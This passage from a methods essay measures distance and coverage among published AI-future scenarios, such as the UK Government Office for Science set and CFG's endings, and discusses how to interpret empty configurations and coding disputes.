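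Manhattan distance also takes account of how large each difference is. For scenarios a and b, it is the sum of the steps between their scores:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₆ − b₆|

For Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the sum is 8.

| Variable | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 3 |
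| Adoption | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Displacement | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

The same calculation for all ten pairs gives these results.

| Pair | Differing values | Summed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation Economy, Take-Off | 5 | 8 |
| Slow Burn, Open Frontier | 5 | 9 |
| Slow Burn, Augmented Growth | 5 | 9 |
| Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | 5 | 10 |
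| Open Frontier, Augmented Growth | 6 | 12 |
| Open Frontier, Transformation Economy | 6 | 12 |
| Open Frontier, Take-Off | 6 | 12 |
| Slow Burn, Transformation Economy | 5 | 13 |
| Augmented Growth, Take-Off | 5 | 14 |
| Slow Burn, Take-Off | 6 | 17 |

The steps add up to 116, so the mean distance is 11.6. Two scenarios at opposite ends of all six scales would be 24 steps apart, but five scenarios can't all be opposites of each other, so the highest possible mean for five is 14.4. Two scores drawn at random from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average, so two random configurations would be 9.6 steps apart on average. The British scenarios are more spread out than that, as one would expect from an office that set out to write contrasting futures.

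Scenario builders have used distance mainly to choose which scenarios to write. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* proposes generating sets of scenarios that are as diverse as possible, partly because many sets stay close to business as usual. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* picks a small, diverse set from the many combinations that remain after a morphological analysis. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) looks for sets that are plausible and comprehensive as well as diverse.

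Diversity alone is a poor target, because a set with the greatest distances can omit some values entirely, as *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) points out. On the British scales, a set with a mean distance of 14.4 would need at least four of its five scenarios to score 1 or 5 on each variable, leaving at most one with a moderate score.

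Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead look for the smallest set of scenarios that includes every value at least once, while keeping the least consistent combination in the set as consistent as possible. Ignoring consistency, five scenarios could cover all 30 British scores (six variables with five scores each), and the mean distance between them would be 12. The actual scenarios cover 24 of the 30. For example, none of them scores 2 or 4 on capability.

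### Mixed and missing values

Summed steps don't work for a table that contains both ordered and unordered variables, or one with blanks. Gower's distance handles both. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is

g(a, b) = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

d is the difference on one variable, and w is that variable's weight. For an unordered variable, d is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical variable, d is the difference between the two values divided by the variable's range, so it also lies between 0 and 1. *Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) notes that a later version by Podani covers ordered categories. A simple alternative is to number the categories and treat the numbers as measurements. If either scenario is missing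 a value, w is 0, which excludes the variable.

The two endings of *AI 2027* have the same timeline, takeoff speed and polarity in the trial coding. They differ on alignment, which adds 1 to the total. On governance, "rules without effect" and "effective rules" are one step apart on a scale that spans two steps, which adds 0.5. Gower's distance is the total divided by the number of variables, 1.5 / 5, or 0.3.

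However, the usual formula takes the range from the data, and none of the five narratives in that trial has the value "no rules". The observed range is then only one step, so governance adds 1 and the distance rises to 0.4. Adding a sixth narrative with no rules would bring the distance back to 0.3, even though neither ending has changed. Using the full range in the codebook avoids this problem.

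Missing values can make two scenarios look more alike than they are. The Agent Economy, one of the endings from the Centre for Future Generations, had scores on only four British variables in the trial coding. All four matched Transformation Economy, so Gower's distance between the two scenarios is 0. They could differ by up to seven steps in total on the two missing variables, security and cooperation, which would raise the distance to 0.29. A researcher should report how many variables each distance is based on, and preferably the range of possible distances.

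Gower's formula also tends to give unordered variables more influence. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that a mismatch on an unordered variable always counts as the maximum difference, while most differences on a numerical variable are smaller. If all values are equally common, an unordered variable with five values adds 0.8 on average, and a five-point scale adds 0.4.

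van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, correct for this by dividing each variable's differences by their mean, so that every variable contributes equally on average. This would hardly affect the British results, since the mean difference is already between 1.8 and 2.0 steps on all six variables.

### Weights, linked variables and unequal steps

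Letting every variable contribute equally may not be fair if several of them partly measure the same thing. Capability, adoption and displacement tend to rise together in the British set, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.76. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the Government Office for Science says it generally assumed that higher capability would drive higher adoption. A difference in AI progress can therefore count up to three times. These three variables account for 11 of the 17 steps between Slow Burn and Take-Off.

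One remedy is to average the differences on the three linked variables and count the result as a single variable. This changes which scenarios are closest and which are furthest apart.

| Pair | Six separate variables | Linked variables averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, Take-Off | 17 (furthest) | 9.7 |
| Augmented Growth, Take-Off | 14 | 10.7 (furthest) |
| Slow Burn, Augmented Growth | 9 | 5.0 (closest) |
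| Transformation Economy, Take-Off | 8 (closest) | 5.3 |

Which version is better depends on the purpose. A labour ministry might want displacement to count in full, while someone studying loss of control might give security the most weight. *Benchmarking distance-based partitioning methods for mixed-type data* (2022) cites Hennig and Liao's argument that a distance measure should deliberately weight each variable by its importance. But a researcher could choose weights that produce an interesting gap. It is safer to fix the weights before calculating anything and to report the equal-weight results as well.

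Another remedy is to replace the variables with uncorrelated combinations of them, known as principal components. Van de Velden and colleagues describe a version that gives less weight to differences that follow the usual pattern and more to those that go against it. A scenario with highly capable AI and little displacement would then stand out. In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) use principal components to generate scenarios. The correlations can come from data or expert judgment.

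The method of van de Velden and colleagues can't be used on the British set, because it needs at least seven scenarios to separate six variables. Even in a large corpus, the correlations would partly reflect authors' habits. If most authors assume that capable AI replaces workers, the correlation between AI capability and job loss reflects that assumption and is weak evidence of how the two are linked in reality.

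Manhattan distance also treats every step on a scale as equal. The British office defined only the two ends of each scale, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

If a coder counted the rise in capability from 3 (average human ability) to 5 (better than experts) as six steps instead of two, Transformation Economy and Take-Off would be 12 steps apart and no longer the closest pair.

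### Distance from an empty configuration

To measure how far an empty configuration is from anything already written, a researcher can calculate its distance to every scenario and keep the smallest. The researcher could then rank all the empty configurations by this distance and start with the most remote, but the results can be badly misleading.

Raising the capability score in Augmented Growth from 3 to 5 and keeping every other score the same gives a configuration 2 steps from Augmented Growth and at least 11 from the other four scenarios, so its nearest distance is 2. Only 257 of the 15,620 empty configurations are within 2 steps of a scenario, so this one would be near the bottom of the ranking.

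Yet it describes a very different world, in which AI outperforms experts at almost everything but acts as intended, nations agree on shared standards, and AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them. No British scenario of 2026 shows life with AI that is both so powerful and so well controlled.

The opposite error is also easy to make. A future that scores 1 on capability, distribution, security and adoption, and 5 on displacement and cooperation, is 11 steps from its nearest scenario, Slow Burn, so it would rank far above the previous example. But this future is hard to believe, because AI replaces large numbers of workers even though it has limited abilities and people use it mainly for certain tasks.

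Distance fails in both cases because it adds up the variables separately, even though a change in capability can alter what the other scores mean. For example, reliable control of a system that struggles with long tasks is useful, but reliable control of one that outperforms every expert could decide who holds power. Nearest distance is therefore best for finding near-duplicates and poor for choosing which future to write about next.

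### How much of the table is filled

The most obvious measure of coverage is the share of configurations that the corpus occupies. Six variables with five scores each give 5⁶, or 15,625, configurations. The five British scenarios occupy five of them, or 0.03 per cent.

This share is always small for a table with more than a few variables, because the number of configurations grows quickly with each one added. It also depends on how finely the codebook divides each variable. With three values per variable, the British scenarios would fill 5 of 729 configurations, and with two values they could fill up to 5 of 64. Aalto and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that assign probabilities to scenarios. They consider the division into levels fairly arbitrary, and a finer division makes each scenario less probable.

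Software testers have a similar problem, since they can't try every combination of settings in a large program. Instead, they often check whether their tests include every combination of two or three settings. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines this kind of coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set. Excluding impossible combinations raises the coverage, but deciding which ones are impossible is a separate task. The calculations below include all combinations, even impossible ones.

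To measure pair coverage for the British scenarios, it helps to group the scores as low (1–2), middle (3) and high (4–5).

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | low | middle | high | low | low | middle |
| Open Frontier | low | high | low | middle | middle | low |
| Augmented Growth | middle | middle | high | high | low | high |
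| Transformation Economy | middle | low | high | high | high | low |
| Take-Off | high | low | low | high | high | low |

Six variables form 15 pairs. Each pair has nine possible combinations of values, such as low capability with high security, so there are 135 combinations in total. One scenario covers 15 of them. Five scenarios would cover 75 if they had no combinations in common, but some of them do.

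- Slow Burn and Augmented Growth share three values (distribution, security and displacement), which form three repeated pairs.
- Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share three values (capability, security and adoption), which form another three.
- Transformation Economy and Take-Off share four values (distribution, adoption, displacement and cooperation), which form six.
- Open Frontier and Take-Off share two values (security and cooperation), which form one.

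Subtracting these 13 repeats from 75 leaves 62 occupied pairs, or 46 per cent of the 135. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes a second measure, which divides the occupied pairs by the most pairs a set of the same size could cover. That maximum is 75 here, so the result is 83 per cent. This measure is useful for comparing corpora of different sizes, because a small corpus can't fill the whole table however varied it is.

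The ceiling of 75 is slightly too high. When a variable has three values, at least two pairs among five scenarios must match on it. Six variables therefore produce at least 12 matches among only ten pairs, so some repetition is unavoidable. The actual maximum for five scenarios is 73.

The next table extends the count from single values to whole configurations.

| Size of combination | Possible | Occupied | Share |
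|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Two values | 135 | 62 | 46% |
| Three values | 540 | 94 | 17% |
| Four values | 1,215 | 74 | 6% |
| Five values | 1,458 | 30 | 2% |
| All six values | 729 | 5 | 0.7% |

Pairs and triples of values are the most informative combinations to check in a small corpus. Nearly all individual values appear in at least one scenario, and nearly all whole configurations are empty regardless of what the scenarios describe. Twelve well-chosen scenarios could cover all 135 pairs, but covering every whole configuration would take 729. A person can also read through 73 empty pairs and consider each one.

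Testers also have reason to concentrate on small combinations because, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the number of additional faults found drops rapidly for combinations of more than two values. Scenario researchers have no comparable evidence that the important features of a future depend on only two variables at a time, so they have reason to check combinations of three as well when the corpus is large enough.

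If the original five scores are left ungrouped, no two British scenarios share a value pair, so they occupy 75 of 375 pairs, the most they could. That count would hide the similarities between Transformation Economy and Take-Off, but grouping the scores can create empty pairs. No scenario scores 3 on security, so all 15 pairs that include middle security are empty, a fifth of the total. The middle group is more likely to be empty because it covers only one score, while the others cover two.

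Capability and security show what an individual gap looks like in this table.

| | Low security | Middle security | High security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Open Frontier | none | Slow Burn |
| **Middle capability** | none | none | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| **High capability** | Take-Off | none | none |

No scenario combines high capability with high security, but the altered version of Augmented Growth would. Measuring pair coverage therefore identifies a future that ranking by distance would have placed near the bottom.

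### Comparison with random scenarios

A coverage figure needs a baseline, because even an unplanned set can cover many value pairs. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a set of spacecraft tests that did not systematically cover every pair but still included every possible value pair for 82 per cent of the pairs of variables. For scenarios, the baseline is how many value pairs the same number of stories would have filled by chance.

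The simplest baseline draws every score at random from 1 to 5. Each score then has a 40 per cent chance of being low, 20 per cent of being middle and 40 per cent of being high. If p is the chance that one scenario has a particular value pair, the chance that at least one of five has it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For low capability with high security, p is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the result is 58 per cent. For two middle values, p is 0.04 and the result is 18 per cent. Adding these chances for all 135 pairs gives an expected total of 58.1, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The British total of 62 is slightly higher, but within one standard deviation of the expected total.

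A stricter baseline keeps the actual scores on each variable and shuffles them among the five scenarios. Three scenarios still have high security, for example, but which three is random. This separates how the scenarios combine values from how often they use each one. The expected total is 64.8, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the British set is now slightly below the baseline.

The two comparisons are compatible. The British office spread its scores on each variable more evenly than random drawing usually would, which raised its coverage. It also repeated combinations slightly more often than shuffling would, perhaps because it treated some variables as linked. But 62 is only 1.3 standard deviations below 64.8, so the repetition could easily be due to chance.

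The shuffled baseline also applies to individual pairs of values. Take-Off is the only scenario with high capability, and three of the five scenarios have high security, so shuffling would leave no scenario with both 40 per cent of the time. The absence of this pair is therefore not good evidence that the office avoided such a future. The 2023 edition included one, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, though it used older scales.

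An empty pair would be more informative in a larger corpus. If 100 scenarios had random scores, the chance of missing even a particular pair of middle values would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. This assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the 100 scenarios came from ten groups of authors that each reused a single configuration, the chance would be 0.96¹⁰, or 66 per cent.

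## Deciding what an empty region means

A coded table shows that a configuration is empty, but not why. Assuming that the coders haven't put a scenario in the wrong cell, there are six possible reasons:

- The definitions of its values contradict each other.
- No plausible chain of events leads to it.
- Authors considered it and left it out because it didn't matter to their readers.
- A text outside the corpus describes it.
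- A text in the corpus describes it, but the table's values are too coarse to show this.
- Nobody has described it.

An empty region is a finding about the literature only if it is empty because nobody has described that future. The other reasons a region can be empty have to do with the definitions, the corpus, the authors' purposes or the world.

### A procedure

A researcher can test each empty configuration in the following order.

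| Step | Question | Test | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the definitions rule it out? | Try to write one sentence in which every value holds | Remove the configuration |
| 2 | Have coarse values hidden it? | Reread the scenarios in neighbouring cells | Split the value and recode |
| 3 | Did authors leave it out on purpose? | Read their notes on method, or ask them | Record the reason and continue |
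| 4 | Does a text outside the corpus describe it? | Search for the events it would involve, and record the queries and the date | Add the text |
| 5 | Is it causally implausible? | Write the shortest chain of events that leads there, and ask a sceptic which step fails | Set it aside, with the disputed step |
| 6 | Is it still empty? | None needed | Treat it as possibly undescribed, as far as the search went |

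The plausibility test comes late because it is the easiest to get wrong. By then the search may also have found a published story, with a chain of events that a sceptic can examine. Scenario builders usually judge plausibility before looking for texts, so they never search for the combinations they reject.

### What one team left out, and why

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a good case because it gave reasons for the four rules that cut its 512 combinations to 210. CFG noted that the discarded combinations often had more than one fault, so the table counts each one only under the first reason that removes it.

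| Reason | What the rule removes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions conflict | A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | 64 |
| Implausible | Escalating rivalry without automated AI research | 112 |
| Less relevant | Unsolved alignment without automated AI research; powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | 126 |
| **Total** | | **302** |

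If the rules about relevance were applied first, they would account for 224 of the 302 missing combinations. In either order, CFG set aside a large share of the combinations without finding them impossible. The conflict between definitions is also doubtful. A large Chinese lead would satisfy both definitions, so the 64 combinations attributed to that conflict don't all fail the one-sentence test.

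CFG thought open-weight models could plausibly match closed ones. It left out the case where this happens without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Two of its stories still come close to this case. In one, Decentralised Mayhem, a company called OmniAI releases a powerful open-weight model in late 2027, and its safeguards hold until a research collective breaks them that December. The story briefly contains the omitted case, but a coder who records only the ending will miss it.

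CFG's scenario A Bright Winter describes a world where progress has stalled and open models are widespread and mostly harmless. Its largest public models pass CFG's threshold for powerful models (10²⁷ operations in training) by mid-2026. CFG doesn't specify whether a company later releases the weights of one of these models, but if one did, the scenario would belong in a cell that CFG meant to exclude. CFG's set seems to lack a future where open models keep up with the best closed ones for years and cause no disaster, which is a narrower gap than "powerful open weights without misuse".

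### When the scale has no room for a future

None of the five British scenarios of 2026 combines high capability with low adoption, although the Government Office for Science says the two could occur together. It adds that fewer workers might lose their jobs in that case.

The combination passes the test of definitions, but even a score of 1 on the adoption scale means widespread use, because AI had already spread that far by 2026. A future in which most people refuse to use AI therefore has no cell, and a researcher who looked only at empty cells would miss it.

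Because the scenarios leave out new British policy, they also exclude one way adoption could be low. The office says public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led to government intervention.

The 2023 edition's Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario roughly fits this cell, so the combination of high capability and fairly low adoption is not new. Finding out whether anyone has described outright refusal would require adding a value for it to the adoption scale before searching.

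### Testing whether events could lead there

Writing chains of events by hand is slow. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that does it automatically. The program starts with a description of the present and a list of permitted events, each with conditions and effects. It returns one story for each configuration that these events can produce within a set number of steps. A configuration is *reachable* if at least one such story exists.

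Their simplified version of a 1972 planning exercise at the oil company Shell has two variables: whether oil producers act together and whether there is war in the Middle East. The producers start united and the region starts at peace. The table shows what the program finds with a limit of three events.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **United producers** | No story, because Shell expected this outcome | War breaks out, the US resupplies Israel, and producers impose an embargo |
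| **Divided producers** | The producers split, and the US economy grows | No story, because the shortest one takes four events |

Both empty cells describe possible situations. One is the starting situation, which the program rejects because every scenario must challenge what the organisation expects. The other needs one more event than the limit allows.

The larger study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. Each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, configurations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, with 65 types of event and a limit of five, the program reaches eight of these configurations, five with one war and three with two.

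The other 32,760 configurations are not impossible. Most are missing because of the limit on events. Every war needs at least a mobilisation and a strike, so three wars would take at least six events. The limit therefore rules out the 32,647 configurations with three or more wars, which leaves 121 in all. One of these is peace between all six countries, which the program excludes as the expected outcome.

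Several other rules shape what is left:

- The program sets each pair's starting relationship mainly from the average tone of one week's news. It starts Iran and Ukraine as hostile but Russia and Ukraine as only tense, so a war between Russia and Ukraine first needs a threat.
- Abdelwahed and colleagues set the cut-offs using eight pairs of countries whose relations were clear. These cut-offs still misclassify India and China as neutral, because talks dominated the news that week.
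- A country can coerce another only if the two have some existing tie or earlier dealings.
- A full attack must follow earlier coercion between the same two countries.
- Each country's action must serve its own aims, answer an action against it or help to bring about an event that does one of these.

The program reaches more configurations as the limit on events rises, from five with four events to nine with six and eleven with seven. With a limit of five events, it never puts China at war, although defence planners take a crisis over Taiwan seriously.

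By 1 January 2026, three of the pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and the program's stories include all three wars. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because Abdelwahed and colleagues published the study after those wars had begun, so hindsight could have influenced which countries they chose. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. Their dates also show that all three pairs were at war at once from 22 to 24 June 2025. The program had wrongly left this configuration empty, because it cannot reach three simultaneous wars in five events.

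Their study of shipping through the Suez Canal has a similar problem. Its three yes-or-no variables are whether the canal is closed, whether ships divert and whether a manufacturer stops production. The program reaches three of the eight combinations, and production continues in all three. But in January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants after ships diverted from the Red Sea. In the model, a manufacturer stops only after it has had several late deliveries and used up its stock, which takes more than the five events the program allows. Raising the limit to seven still produces no stoppage.

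Finding a chain of events that leads to a future is therefore useful evidence that the future is plausible, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it isn't. This matters for AI scenarios because a model of them would depend heavily on its author's choice of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues could use an established classification of political events for the war study, but for the shipping study they had to assemble 17 types of event from several sources and decide how each one worked. A model of AI scenarios would probably be more like the shipping study.

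### A worked example: secure, cooperative and very capable AI

No British scenario of 2026 scores high on capability, security and cooperation together. The steps of the procedure show whether this is a gap.

The three values are compatible as defined. A scenario can have AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything and acts as intended, while nations agree on shared standards.

Splitting the coarse scores more finely doesn't help, because Take-Off, the only very capable scenario from 2026, is neither secure nor cooperative. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, from 2023, is secure but not cooperative.

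**Purpose.** The Government Office for Science says more positive futures are possible with the right intervention, and its scenarios leave out British intervention. That explains only part of the absence, because Augmented Growth still includes strong international cooperation.

**Other texts.** The earlier trial coding already gave the right values to Licensed Utopia, one of CFG's endings. A short search in October 2026 found another scenario with similar values, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan depends on a joint system for regulating AI.

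The slowdown doesn't keep capability low. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions that GDP could double every year, and Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a treaty that slows the race but advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes companies in several countries scaling up slowly and safely.

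The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but the plan still counts as a scenario because it tells a story about how the future comes about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is less clearly a scenario. It includes the text of an example treaty and a staged route towards it, but is mainly an argument for a policy. The treaty is also meant to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, so the paper fits a neighbouring cell with lower capability.

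**Plausibility.** The published stories describe a chain of events that leads to this future. A sceptic could still doubt that the United States and China would agree to such close verification, or that researchers would solve alignment in time. Those doubts are about whether the future is likely or achievable, and they don't show that it is impossible.

The cell is therefore occupied if coders use each story's ending. If they score everything as of 2030, as the British office does, it might still be empty, because CFG's treaty comes in 2031 and Plan A's superintelligence arrives in 2040. The two stories are also not independent, since the earlier rule for grouping linked authors would put both organisations in one group.

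The published scenarios may still be missing a secure, cooperative world in which AI outperforms experts but most people keep their jobs. In the altered version of Augmented Growth that drew attention to this cell, AI mostly helps workers. Neither Licensed Utopia, which scores 4 on displacement, nor Plan A, in which most people have no paid work, describes this narrower future.

Augmented Growth suggests how that might happen, because laws, social expectations and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks. The weakest part of this explanation is the assumption that these barriers would last once AI could do the work better and more cheaply, and the office warns that they may not. A short search also cannot establish that nobody has told this story, so it is only a candidate gap.

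### Objections to coverage as a goal

A map can't show a variable that its makers never thought of, but people can notice missing variables as they use it. For example, the British office separated job displacement from adoption after peer reviewers commented on the first edition. Coders can also list important details that don't fit the codebook and add a variable when the same detail keeps appearing.

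That method works only for things that somebody has written down or noticed. A model can even produce a future that belongs in the right cell while missing the event that caused it. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program correctly included ships diverting from the Panama Canal, but it had them going around South America because of a blockage. During the drought that began in 2023, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which wasn't an option in the model. Someone who checked only the final values would think the model had captured what happened.

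Another objection is that authors write scenarios to help people make decisions, not to fill a grid. CFG limited itself to about ten scenarios because it didn't want to overwhelm readers. Writing a story for every cell would waste effort, and a coverage target could reward minor variations that nobody needs. Defenders of mapping can answer that a map helps readers see what a small set has left out, without obliging anyone to fill the gaps.

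The open-weight future missing from CFG's scenarios shows why that can matter. Suppose a ministry wants to run public services on open models and tests the plan against scenarios chosen partly because they involve misuse. Restrictions on open models could then look better than they should, because fewer of the tests would show restrictions that have drawbacks and prevent no disaster. The reply is strong here, but it doesn't provide a general rule, because the table doesn't show which omissions matter to the ministry, and an imaginative researcher could think of someone who would use a scenario for almost any empty cell.

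The hardest objection to answer is that judgements about consistency may repeat the authors' assumptions. CFG ruled out escalating rivalry without automated AI research because it thought governments would not make AI a high enough security priority without rapid, self-reinforcing progress. In the British office's Open Frontier, progress slows and AI never fully automates AI research, yet state cyberwarfare drives escalation and conflict in East Asia limits chip supply. The story shows that another team found intense conflict believable without fully automated research, though it isn't a direct counterexample because the huge national projects that CFG's definition of rivalry requires don't appear in it.

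Researchers can limit the damage by keeping each exclusion separate and reversible. Dropping CFG's rule on rivalry while keeping the other three would restore 42 combinations, raising the total from 210 to 252. A researcher can then check whether a proposed gap is among those 42 and ask someone who disagrees with the rule to judge the gap. CFG sought challenges through internal discussion and from outside experts, and it acknowledges that people differ about what is plausible.

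This makes the assumptions easier to inspect but doesn't show which are right. Outside experts may share the authors' views, particularly if they belong to the same network. A program can apply rules more consistently than people do, but as Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge, its results still depend on the choices of whoever wrote the rules.

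## How coding disputes change the gaps

Coders make mistakes, publishers contradict themselves, and researchers define the same variable differently. Any of these can fill or create a gap even though no one has written anything new. The procedure for judging empty regions didn't account for this, because it assumed that every scenario was already in its correct cell.

### How small errors add up

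Suppose coders record each of six variables correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors on different variables are unrelated. They would then assign a scenario to its correct configuration only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). To assign 90 per cent of scenarios correctly, they would need to code each variable correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

Six yes-or-no variables give 64 cells. If only one scenario belongs in a cell, there is a 47 per cent chance that coders put it in a different cell. The correct cell then looks like a gap, unless coders wrongly put another scenario there.

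In a crowded part of the table, coding errors are at least as likely to hide a real gap as to create a false one. If a cell is truly empty but 20 scenarios differ from it on just one variable, each has a 5.9 per cent chance of being coded into it by mistake (0.1 × 0.9⁵). The chance that this happens to at least one of them is 70 per cent.

Coding errors also make a corpus of scenarios look more varied and less clustered than it is. If ten scenarios all belong in one cell, random errors would spread them over nearly five cells on average.

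Pairs of values are coded more reliably than whole configurations, because only two codes have to be right. Coders would record a given pair correctly 81 per cent of the time. If three scenarios contain the pair, the chance that coders miss it in all three is 0.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a whole configuration that three scenarios share.

These figures depend on the errors being unrelated. If all the errors fell on the same few difficult scenarios, 90 per cent of scenarios would still be in the right cell, but only 40 per cent would be if no scenario had more than one error. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, since a vague scenario is hard to code on several variables.

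### Two versions of the British scores

Sometimes a publisher gives two values for the same scenario. In its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science prints scores and also describes its charts in words. Slow Burn scores 4 on security in the text but around 5 in the chart description, and Augmented Growth scores 5 on cooperation in the text but around 4 in the chart description. An annex also gives Slow Burn a different distribution score from the one in the main text.

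The original calculation made Transformation Economy and Take-Off the closest pair, at 8 steps apart. Changing the disputed scores changes that result.

| Scores used | Slow Burn to Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy to Take-Off | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 9 | 8 | Transformation Economy and Take-Off |
| Chart descriptions for the two disputed scores | 7 | 8 | Slow Burn and Augmented Growth |
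| The same, with the annex's distribution score | 8 | 8 | tie |

The main text is more reliable than the chart descriptions because it gives an exact score for each variable, while the descriptions are only approximate. One description places Slow Burn's displacement "just above 0", although the lowest possible score is 1. Even so, a one-step difference between two pairs is too small to establish which scenarios are most alike.

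The chart descriptions do not change the gaps. Scores are grouped as low, middle and high, and both 4 and 5 count as high, so the British set still covers 62 of the 135 possible pairs of values.

A changed score affects coverage only if it crosses a boundary between groups. The annex's score does, because it moves Slow Burn's distribution from 3 (middle) to 2 (low). Three pairs become empty and four fill, which raises the total number of filled pairs to 63. One of the newly filled pairs is low capability with low distribution, a future in which a few companies monopolise fairly limited AI. A researcher using the main text might list that future as a gap, while one using the annex would find it in Slow Burn.

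### Exclusion rules with two meanings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has a rule that excludes open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, but its explanation suggests the rule should exclude those with adequate guardrails. Either version leaves a grid of 210 combinations. The two grids share 140 (2 × 5 × 7 × 2), so a third of each grid (70 combinations) is missing from the other.

The explanation is probably what CFG intended, since its ending Decentralised Mayhem is about the misuse of an open-weight model. But neither pair matches that intention exactly. CFG's guardrails cover only closed models and biological design tools, so a world where these guardrails work but criminals misuse an open model would count as having adequate guardrails. The corrected rule would exclude that world, even though it contains the misuse CFG wanted to explore.

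CFG also defines a narrow US lead over China in two ways, as less than a year in its list of parameters and as at least a year where it explains its exclusions. The difference affects its rule against combining a narrow lead with a clear front-runner when there is no multilateral agreement. The table applies both definitions to three invented futures without an agreement.

| Future | Clear front-runner? | "Narrow" means less than a year ahead | "Narrow" means at least a year ahead |
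|---|---|---|---|
| One American company is two years ahead of everyone | yes | not narrow, so kept | narrow, so excluded |
| One Chinese company is two years ahead of everyone | yes | narrow, so excluded | not narrow, so kept |
| Several American companies are level with each other and two years ahead of China | no | not narrow, so kept | narrow, but kept |

The definition determines whether the grid can include American dominance or Chinese dominance, though the number of combinations is the same either way. "Less than a year" fits the word "narrow" better, so the version in the explanation is probably a slip. A coder who worked only from the explanation would still exclude the wrong future.

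### What counts as a fast takeoff

Researchers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. The earlier trial coding of five narratives measured takeoff from human-level AI. Here, its "under one year" value is labeled "fast", and every other stated answer is labeled "not fast". A second version measures takeoff from the superhuman coder instead. A third uses CFG's definition of a discontinuous takeoff, which allows at most one month between half-automated research and superintelligence.

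| Narrative | Under a year from human-level AI | Under a year from superhuman coder | Under a month from half-automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | fast (5 months) | fast (9 months) | not fast |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | fast (9 months) | not fast (13 months) | not fast |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | not stated | not stated | not fast |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | not fast | not fast | not fast |
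| Silicon Blackmail | not fast | not fast | not fast |
| **Pairs that include "fast"** | **6** | **4** | **0** |
| **Pairs that include "not fast"** | **6** | **8** | **9** |

The last two rows count how many values on the other four variables appear alongside each takeoff value. Starting the clock at the superhuman coder affects four pairs:

- Fast takeoff with AI that acts as intended becomes empty.
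- Fast takeoff with effective rules becomes empty.
- A takeoff that is not fast, with powerful AI before 2030, fills.
- A takeoff that is not fast, with one actor in power, fills.

The two pairs that become empty are the ones with good outcomes. A funder could conclude that nobody has described a fast takeoff that ends well, when the gap appears only because the slowdown ending takes 13 months from the new starting point.

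CFG's definition has a larger effect. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, an AI system is already better than human AI researchers, but superintelligence takes at least four more months, so neither ending qualifies as discontinuous. Compared with the original coding, three pairs with "not fast" would be filled: those with powerful AI before 2030, one actor in power, and misaligned AI. All six pairs with "fast" would become empty, even though the table includes a story in which AI goes from human-level to superhuman in five months.

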